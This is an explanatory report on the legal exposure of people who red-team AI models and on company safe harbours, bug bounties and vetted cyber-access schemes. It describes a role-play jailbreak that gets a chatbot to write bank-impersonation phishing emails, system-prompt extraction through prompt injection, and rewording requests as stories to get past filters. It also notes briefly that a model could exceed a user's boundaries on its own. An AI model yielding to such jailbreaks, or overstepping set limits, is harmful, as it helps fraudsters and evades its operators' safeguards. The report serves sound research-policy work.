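Almost all of this risk is theoretical. Neither the U.S. Copyright Office's account of the 2024 petition nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis of it cites a lawsuit or prosecution against anyone for good-faith testing of an AI model. The researchers who supported the petition had every reason to cite such a case, so the lack of one is reasonable evidence that cases were rare or absent up to 2024. However, a private letter from a company's lawyers could easily have gone unreported.

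The nearest examples involve commercial opponents. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Office found no clear link between this accusation and section 1201. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for theft of trade secrets, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract its system prompt. A company would be less keen to sue a safety researcher than a competitor, but the suit shows that at least one company is willing to treat prompts as a means of theft.

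### A worked example

Suppose a graduate student has an ordinary subscription to a chatbot. The chatbot refuses to write an email that impersonates a bank, but the student finds that it will write one as part of a play about fraudsters. The student tries 200 versions of the prompt by hand, saves the replies and publishes a paper with the success rate, a few shortened replies and the wording of the prompt. The student never sends any of the emails.

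**Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.** The student had a valid account and did not access anyone else's files, so *Van Buren* makes a charge unlikely to succeed. The Justice Department's policy probably helps too, since a weakness that lets criminals produce phishing emails is arguably a security flaw and the student took care to avoid harm. To sue, the company would have to show losses of at least $5,000, perhaps by counting its investigators' time. Its case would be stronger if it had banned the student after 50 attempts and the student had made the other 150 from a new account.

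**Section 1201.** According to the Copyright Office, the role-play prompt is not circumvention. Publishing it must be judged under a separate part of the section, which bans supplying tools designed for circumvention. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). But if using the prompt is not circumvention, the prompt is hardly a tool for it. A program that broke into the company's login system would be much riskier to publish.

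**Trade secrets.** A made-up email from a bank reveals nothing about how the model works. If the chatbot had also recited its system prompt, publishing the prompt would give the company a plausible trade-secret claim, and the student could greatly reduce that risk by leaving it out of the paper. Under the telecommunications agency's reading of section 1201, extracting the prompt might be circumvention even if the student never published it.

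**Contract.** The student has almost certainly broken the terms if they resemble OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the company can close the student's account without going to court. If the company sued, a court might award little or no money, and it would probably hesitate to order someone who never held confidential information to delete accurate research.

The answers depend on what the student asked the model to produce. If the test had involved sexual images of children, producing them could itself have been a crime, regardless of how the student got past the refusal.

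## What would a safe harbour protect?

An AI company could remove most of these risks itself by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. For years, software companies have promised not to sue testers, but usually only those looking for ordinary security bugs. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 22 co-authors published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asks AI companies to make both promises and to cover testing for safety failures as well.

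An open letter released with the paper made the same request and also called for fairer access to the models. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed it.

The paper draws partly on its authors' own experience, since Midjourney banned one of them, the artist Reid Southen. Its evidence that researchers hold back comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some people had picked milder topics, such as prompts that produce text instead of images, and some had shared their findings only with close contacts. The paper concedes that this sample leaves out everyone who never started such research. The conversations are decent evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is.

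### The two promises

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that addresses each of the main US claims. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any term of service that forbids the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make the researcher's good faith known. The paper's abstract describes this as "indemnifying" research, but the draft doesn't oblige a company to pay anyone's legal costs.

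A company can waive only its own legal claims. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, although a written statement that it had authorised the research would make a hacking charge much harder to prove. It also can't legalise material that is a crime to produce. For tests that could produce such material, the paper asks governments to issue guidance or create their own protections.

The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise people for good-faith research, hear appeals openly, and reopen any account it closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company. That promise would be hard to reconcile with terms like Anthropic's, which forbid conduct that could damage Anthropic's reputation.

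Researchers would take on duties in return, most of them familiar from software security. They would test only the systems the company had put in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

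The proposal differs from existing promises in scope. Both safe harbours would cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks, hate speech and biased replies. A traditional security safe harbour covers things like breaking into another user's account.

### Pre-approval and appeals

Someone still has to decide which accounts belong to researchers. Longpre and colleagues don't want companies to do this alone, because a company might favour people it likes. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get into its access programme, and that people without connections may never hear back.

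The paper first suggests letting trusted outside bodies approve researchers in advance. A university or non-profit would hold its own set of API keys, give them to the researchers it vouches for, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The US National AI Research Resource, a government pilot that shares computing power and other resources with researchers, could help choose the first partners. The paper acknowledges that the plan would do little good if companies accepted only a handful of partners or left out their critics.

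The second suggestion, for companies that won't share control, is an appeals process with published criteria, a deadline and preferably an independent reviewer. An appendix combines the two in a procedure that would work roughly like this:

1. The researcher registers a project beforehand, giving names, affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics the work will touch.
2. When the company's software flags an account, staff look for a matching registration. If there is none, they may suspend the account.
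3. If there is one, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the flagged prompts fit the registered plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have doubts, they may suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor with their reasons.
5. The researcher can appeal and should get an answer within, say, 30 days.

The promise covers anyone doing good-faith research, but the procedure meant to carry it out helps only researchers who registered first and have institutional backing. Southen, who is listed on the paper without an affiliation, would fail the first check in step 3.

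### The 2024 survey

The paper also compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered full protection for safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API if testers reported any forbidden output, but made no explicit legal promise, according to a post by the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

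Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they blocked a request, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a published way to appeal. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the people involved, which helps explain why so few cases are public. It also reports that companies often enforced their rules loosely, so a researcher could break OpenAI's terms for months without hearing anything.

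After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the proposal describes the wording as ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same survey.

### What developers promise now

Anthropic has since added an appeals form, but its legal promise still leaves out most model testing. Its bug bounty policy, updated on 7 May 2026, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher made a good-faith effort. It asks anyone who finds a jailbreak to email the details, but doesn't promise to protect people who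 go looking for jailbreaks. An older disclosure programme, which Anthropic (2026) closed on the same day, had also ruled out "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply when one opens. The public bounty accepts some findings that seem to require breaking OpenAI's terms, including replies that expose proprietary information about a model's reasoning. A careful tester would want written confirmation that the bounty overrides the terms.

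A separate OpenAI policy on technical vulnerabilities directs jailbreak reports to other channels. In June 2026, OpenAI's general disclosure page welcomed "hackers acting in good faith" but made no promise about lawsuits, and referred readers to the company's bounty programme for detailed rules. Neither that page nor the safety bounty announcement repeats the 2024 wording on academic research.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes AI companies' bug bounties as of July 2025. Google paid for some attacks on models, including prompt attacks and the extraction of training data, but not for jailbreaks. Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty for model flaws. These exclusions don't prove that Google or Meta would act against a jailbreaker, because a company may tolerate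 testing that it doesn't pay for.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published reporting instructions that were valid until June 2026. They gave a safety email address for jailbreaks and sent security bugs to a bounty on HackerOne. Testers took part "at your own risk", and xAI capped its own liability to them at $200. The instructions contained no promise not to sue.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on openness, includes an indicator for whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith outside evaluators. Under a literal reading, a company could meet this indicator by disclosing a policy of suing all such evaluators, so a good score would not by itself mean that researchers are safe from legal action.

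### HackerOne's standard text

A company that wants to go further can now adopt a standard text instead of writing its own promise. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), the bounty platform that Anthropic and xAI use, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for its customers to adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, explained why it was needed in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She said the Justice Department's charging policy had reassured security researchers, but "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI before turning to companies.

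An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by declaring that good-faith AI research is authorised. After saying so in public, it could hardly sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by arguing that its own terms made the access unauthorised.

The adopter then exempts the research "on a limited basis" from any term of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. The graduate student who tried 200 versions of a role-play prompt would no longer be in breach of contract. HackerOne doesn't define the limit, but presumably the ordinary terms still apply to everything else the student does with the account.

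The safe harbour also includes a promise not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing the technology that protects the model. Covering bypassing rules out a claim under section 1201. Because the promise covers legal action in general, it should also rule out a trade-secret claim, which many older safe harbours leave open. Researchers who extract a system prompt would still need to be careful, since HackerOne lists "exfiltration of sensitive data" as something that may not count as good faith.

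If a third party sues the researcher, the adopter will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the adopter has the information. That could be useful evidence in court, but the adopter doesn't promise to provide or pay for a lawyer.

HackerOne's definition of good faith resembles the Justice Department's but covers more kinds of problem. Research must aim to find, test or fix "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a racist reply qualifies as well as a leaked password. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. Job applicants screened by an employer's model are not its users, so a study of how it treats them would have to count as making the system itself safer. It probably would, but an opposing lawyer could argue otherwise.

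Researchers may count as acting in bad faith if they withhold findings until the company pays, or if they copy a model to build a competing product. HackerOne tells researchers who are unsure to ask the company first.

The text also has limits that a researcher could easily miss. It binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. A hospital that adopts the text for a chatbot running on an OpenAI model could authorise tests of the chatbot, but it couldn't waive OpenAI's terms, and many jailbreaks of the chatbot would also be jailbreaks of the model. The protection applies only to research "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher who publishes without telling the company isn't protected, and neither is one who is still writing up the results when the programme closes. It's unclear whether the text protects someone whose attacks all fail, and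 who may see nothing to report.

The table compares the 2024 proposal with HackerOne's text and with Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's text | Anthropic's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and harmful replies | Covered | Covered | Out of scope |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not specified | Anthropic alone |
| Terms that forbid the research | Waived | Waived "on a limited basis" | No waiver |
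| Lawsuits by the company | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out for research within the policy |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the good faith known | The same, on request | No promise |
| Closed accounts | Appeal and reinstatement | No promise | No promise |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No rule | After Anthropic confirms in writing |

The row on closed accounts matters most in practice. Lawsuits against good-faith testers are rare or unknown, while companies suspend accounts every day. HackerOne's waiver removes the usual ground for a suspension, since the research no longer breaks the rules, but an automated filter can't detect that the waiver applies. The adopter doesn't promise to reopen an account that its software has closed, so the student could be safe from a lawsuit and still be unable to finish the study.

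No major model developer is publicly known to have adopted the text. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne page, but in May 2026 the AI safe harbour field in the data behind Anthropic's page was blank. Anthropic's older programme did include HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for ordinary security research. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment when the text came out, but neither replied before the article was published.

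### Telling everyone a flaw affects

A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw, but it doesn't ensure that the right people hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses that problem. It is a companion proposal by Longpre and another group of co-authors, who specialise in software security, machine learning, law and policy. It uses "flaw" rather than "vulnerability" to include harmful behaviour as well as security holes.

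The proposal has three parts. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow shared rules of engagement, which would make it easier for a company to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour to those who submit them. The industry would build shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected.

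The third part is the most novel for AI, because the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Today a researcher who finds one has to write to each developer separately and hope that its terms allow the test. Companies that have built products on those models may never hear about the jailbreak. Software security has long had coordinating bodies that can warn many vendors at once and agree on a publication date.

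Agreeing on that date could be harder for AI. Anthropic asks researchers not to discuss a vulnerability until it gives them written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A fixed 90-day period stops a company from keeping a report secret indefinitely. But some jailbreaks will still have no fix after 90 days, and thieves would have a strong incentive to steal a shared list of them. The body that kept the list would need good security and a rule for flaws that still have no fix.

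### Legislation

Companies have little reason to give up legal options unless forced to. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. All three had worked on the original proposal, which they took to Congress. They asked lawmakers to extend a safe harbour in a bill on social media research to cover generative AI, and to widen a Defense Department bounty programme from security flaws to unsafe model behaviour.

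*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, along with protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, has no safe harbour for testers. But it requires the state's emergency services office to let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so an outsider can take a serious finding to the state as well as to the company.

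Other states have done no more. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review by disclose.io, covers ten frontier AI bills (four already law) in seven states as of 24 August 2026. None of them makes researchers liable for anything or contains a safe harbour for good-faith security research. The review focuses mainly on people who use a model to test other systems, but it also covers every clause that mentions "good faith". Those clauses apply to statements by developers or whistleblowing by employees, not to independent testing.

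Connecticut came closest to helping testers. Its law, whose sections on frontier developers took effect on 1 October 2026, defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. A penetration test done with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, and developers need not treat it as one when they plan for catastrophic risks. The review recommends the wording to other states but notes that a definition is weaker than a safe harbour, because it doesn't forbid developers from treating the test as misuse. The definition does even less for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, because jailbreaking usually impairs no data or system and so would not have counted as a cyberattack anyway.

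New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic AI research from the duties it places on developers. A university that builds a large model therefore avoids the paperwork meant for companies, but its researchers gain no right to test anyone else's model. Independent researchers get no equivalent exemption.

The review asks legislators to add a sentence saying that nothing in their bill requires a developer to restrict good-faith security research on systems that the user is allowed to test. The bills don't require this now, but the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers questions about hacking. People who test the models themselves would instead need a sentence that limits what a developer can do to them.

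The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in the areas it covers. It has no provision for security research either, and as of late August, Congress had not scheduled a hearing on it. Elsewhere, the EU's code of practice includes commitments on outside evaluators, and the hacking laws of a few countries include a defence for good-faith security research.

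### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour that protected everyone who made that claim would also protect attackers, such as someone who wants a working recipe for a nerve agent.

Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that attackers would pose as researchers to claim the legal safe harbour. The protection depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who uses a jailbreak on a victim, sells it or hides it from the company has broken the conditions, and the company can sue as before, so lying about being a researcher gains an attacker nothing. Fear of a breach-of-contract claim also seems unlikely to deter many criminals who are willing to risk prison for fraud.

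Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account protections, because it can't undo the help a model has already given an attacker. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they argue that more testing creates no extra risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A well-funded intelligence agency may well find them, but a lone extortionist might not, and a published jailbreak that nobody can fix saves that person the work. The confidentiality rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

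Registration would make it harder for attackers to pose as researchers, because they would need a real affiliation, a believable research plan and a supervisor who confirms it. The 2024 paper expects this to stop the vast majority of malicious users. That may be right, because most of them would rather open a new account than invent a supervisor. But the paper has no data on this and acknowledges that the trade-off needs more study. Someone who stole a university's API key would also benefit from the university's reputation until somebody noticed the theft.

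Judging conduct afterwards and vetting people beforehand fail in different ways. If a company waits to judge, it will sometimes help an attacker who is out of reach by the time it finds out, perhaps in a country where it can't sue. Honest researchers also can't be sure they are protected until someone has ruled on their case. A student whose account stays closed for a month during an appeal may miss a deadline even if the appeal succeeds.

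Vetting beforehand gives the researcher more certainty, but it shuts out people who have no institution to vouch for them. It also suits planned studies better than unexpected findings. Someone registered to study bias might notice that a certain phrase makes the model reveal private data. Investigating it would go beyond the registered plan, and an account flagged then would fail the second check in step 3. Approval is also weak evidence of what a person will do a year later, so a company that vets people still has to monitor them.

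How much harm each mistake does depends on the test. If Midjourney had left Southen's account open and the artist had turned out to be a fraud, the harm would have been a few more infringing pictures, so the company had little reason not to let the project continue and review the work afterwards. When someone asks how to get a dangerous pathogen past a supplier's checks, misjudging them even once could be disastrous, so the company has a much stronger reason to find out who is asking before it answers.

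## How do companies vet outsiders for wider access?

AI companies run two kinds of programme that check who outsiders are before giving them more than the public gets. Researcher-access programmes give free credits, and occasionally early models, to people who study AI. Trusted-access schemes reduce how often models refuse sensitive tasks for verified users, most of whom are security professionals.

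### Credits for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of API credits, which last a year and work only on models that are already public. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* restricts it to nonprofits that do research and people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation. Applicants submit a proposal, and OpenAI checks whether it fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant and the institution are genuine.

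OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, so anyone who wants to test a new model in its first week will have to pay for it. OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with little money or institutional support, but the affiliation rule would probably shut out independent testers such as Reid Southen.

OpenAI also offers credits for research that its own rules appear to forbid. The programme's areas of interest include new approaches to red teaming and how well models hold up against adversarial prompts, yet recipients must still follow the usage policies. An approved proposal might count as an invitation to test the model, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it does. The graduate student who tried 200 versions of a role-play prompt could therefore win credits for that study and then lose the account for carrying it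 out. Researchers who lose access because of safety work have to appeal through the help centre, like any other customer.

OpenAI asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy* before they apply. In it, the company says it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse of the API. That wording could cover fixing a flaw before the paper comes out, or pressing the author to leave out a working prompt. OpenAI also asks researchers to report any safety problem to the company immediately.

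Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offers free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but no access to non-public or experimental models. A separate programme, AI for Science, offers credits to academics and nonprofits working on scientific topics Anthropic considers a high priority. Anthropic says more bluntly than OpenAI that recipients of these credits get no exemption from its usage policy, and that its enforcement team will act if an organisation's prompts break the rules often enough. Under the programme's August 2026 rules, Anthropic chooses the winners "in its sole discretion", and applicants agree to accept its decisions.

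Early access to a model is more useful to a tester than free credits, because the tester can find flaws before the model is released. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited use of the models to safety research and allowed OpenAI to review researchers' prompts and end their access to any feature without notice. The terms did not require researchers to give OpenAI feedback and added no restriction on publishing, but OpenAI's business terms still applied in full.

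OpenAI has since started a Safety Fellowship for people outside the company. Fellows get a stipend, computing power and mentoring from OpenAI's staff, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a benchmark. The fellowship's priority subjects include safety evaluation and severe misuse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows also get API credits but cannot use OpenAI's internal systems.

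Google mostly brings outside researchers in-house. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes student and fellowship programmes that place people on research teams at Google and its DeepMind unit for several months. They may learn more than an API customer could, but they can hardly act as independent critics while they are there. Microsoft and Meta support outside work through grants, academic partnerships and residencies. The grants pay for researchers' time but don't by themselves change what the terms of service allow.

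### Trusted Access for Cyber, February to November 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Its new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was better at hacking than any model it had released before, and OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate security work. Users could avoid some of these interruptions by verifying their identity. Researchers and teams who wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited everyone from stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

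In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reserves the top tier for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code.

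GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5, only more willing to help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the difference with a known flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites:

- **Ordinary GPT-5.5** refused to write a program that exploits the flaw, and offered to help detect it instead.
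- **GPT-5.5 for approved users** wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. It refused to run the exploit against a live website.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** built a tool for attacking the live site and checked that it worked on a local test server.

OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests about advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login, while the Blue version answered 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference to someone hired to carry out such attacks, though the figures don't measure how much it helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for.

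In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to stay within the boundaries that a researcher sets. That is a sensible addition after the Hugging Face intrusion, since having a trustworthy user does little to prevent a model from exceeding those boundaries on its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

### Getting into Daybreak, and losing access

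An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. Before the identity check, applicants must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. They must also register a physical security key, a small device used to confirm who is logging in; a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI may still turn down someone who completes every step.

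Organisations go through a longer process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, followed by a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, a verification company. OpenAI then does its own review and decides which tier the organisation may use. Red requires separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further one. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved internet addresses.

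After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, employees who log in through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. This limits the damage if someone steals an ordinary employee's account.

Individuals can get only Blue, with a few exceptions that OpenAI mentions but does not explain. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier mainline models, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. An independent researcher who buys the key and passes the identity check therefore still faces the usual refusals on OpenAI's strongest model.

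Both tiers are only for authorised work, and some requests stay blocked even under Red. Members can't resell their access or use it to serve customers. Firms such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the models into customer products only through a separate partner arrangement.

Daybreak approval from OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention, under which a company stores no prompts or replies. OpenAI said in April that it might limit zero data retention for its more permissive models because it would know less about who was using them and why. Customers with zero data retention who want GPT-6 Cyber through the API generally have to set up Private Safety Processing first.

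Members can lose access without misusing anything. For instance, someone who removes the security key from their account can lose approval and must then verify again and reapply. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result.

OpenAI has also withdrawn Blue access from some individuals by mistake, because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing access through the fault after more than a month and then failing the new check. Support staff reportedly said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. The account is unconfirmed but consistent with OpenAI's published rules.

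### Anthropic, from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, under the name Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number at about 40 organisations. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. The partners could use it to find flaws in software before attackers did, and Anthropic later began telling them they were generally free to disclose their involvement and share their findings. But with so few users, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check its account of how dangerous the model was.

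Other customers could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards on Anthropic's public models. At first the programme had one level of access and a short application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, which excluded organisations with zero data retention. In October, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and included Mythos models in all of them.

**Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. It is the only tier open to individuals, who must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe their security work.

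**Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and writing exploits. An organisation can name up to 75 users. It must run background checks and prove that it already does this work. As proof, a security firm can cite a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither can show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, advertises its services publicly and has a recent report or client reference.

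**Specialized Access** is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and list what they can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government. The Glasswing partners moved into this tier without new approval for current models.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. If an organisation using the API exceeds its quota for one of the two upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

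In April, OpenAI offered wide access while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few dozen partners. By December, those positions had partly reversed. A bug hunter with Defense Access could use Claude Mythos 5.2 with loosened safeguards, while someone with Daybreak Blue faced the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. The bug hunter still can't use Mythos for a full penetration test.

By default, Anthropic keeps members' data and requires that people can review automated safety alerts. The programme is mostly unavailable through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support that review. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This should help security firms, whose prompts may contain a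 client's code or details of an unfixed flaw.

An organisation can fail vetting for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. In its October guidance, Anthropic says it considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

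### Access for biologists

Anthropic was vetting people for exemptions from its weapons filters before it had a programme for hackers. In a May 2025 report on its stronger safeguards, it said it let some users work without these filters, which restricted its models' replies. Staff checked by hand whether each organisation was legitimate, had followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure.

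By November 2026, Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program, which its usage policy names alongside the one for cybersecurity. The policy leaves the entry requirements to the programme and describes them in much less detail than Anthropic's help page describes those for hackers.

Biologists need a verification scheme like this because Anthropic's filters can block harmless research. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, which blocked a good deal of harmless work, and narrowed the filter over the following weeks with advice from experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Even a well-drawn filter can block some legitimate work, and verification can help the people affected.

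Deciding whom to trust is harder in biology than in hacking. A penetration tester can produce a letter of permission from the target's owner, but a virologist studying influenza has no owner to ask, so the company has to rely more on the laboratory's reputation. The difference also shows in the usage policy, which exempts authorised security research but has no similar exemption from its ban on making pathogens deadlier or more transmissible.

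### The schemes compared

The table covers OpenAI's research credits and the cybersecurity schemes as they stood in late November and early December 2026.

| Scheme | Evidence asked for | Who decides | What is unlocked | Data kept | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Affiliation and a research proposal | OpenAI | Up to $1,000 of credits, with no change to safeguards | No rule specific to the programme | New application; help-centre appeal against a ban |
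| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Identity check, paid plan, physical security key | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | Yes, by default | Another attempt if offered; support can't override the result |
| Daybreak Red | Business check, review of the organisation, single sign-on | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval | Yes, by default | No formal appeal; account team handles corrections |
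| Anthropic Defense Access | Identity or business check, description of work, security measures | Anthropic | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Yes, unless exempt | New application after seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The above, plus background checks and proof of past testing work | Anthropic | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Yes, unless exempt | New application after seven days |
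| Anthropic Specialized Access | Permission to test critical systems, and a list of what Red Team Access blocks | Anthropic, with the US government | Testing critical infrastructure | Yes, unless exempt | New application after seven days |

None of these schemes permits members to test the model's own safeguards. Anthropic warns that its filters will sometimes block work that a member's tier allows. Its ban on jailbreaking still applies to members, so under a strict reading, a member who got around such a block by rewording the request as a story would be breaking the rules.

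A company's red team could still measure Claude's hacking skill on a mock network. But the results wouldn't show how easily a criminal with an ordinary account could get the same help, because the red team works with looser safeguards. To test that, the team would have to turn off its special access and attack the public safeguards, which it has no permission to do. OpenAI arranges separate tests of its safeguards with government institutes, and Anthropic does so with invited jailbreakers.

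### What "vetted" means

The companies argue that vetting lets them help more people. A model that treats all users alike has to refuse any request that would be dangerous from the worst person who might send it. If the company knows that the sender works for a hospital's security team, the model can answer. OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and its *Daybreak securing the world* argues that defensive tools should not be concentrated "in the hands of a few". The React demonstration supports the basic argument, since an approved user got a working test for a real flaw where the public got a refusal. Verification also helps the company identify and act against anyone who abuses the access.

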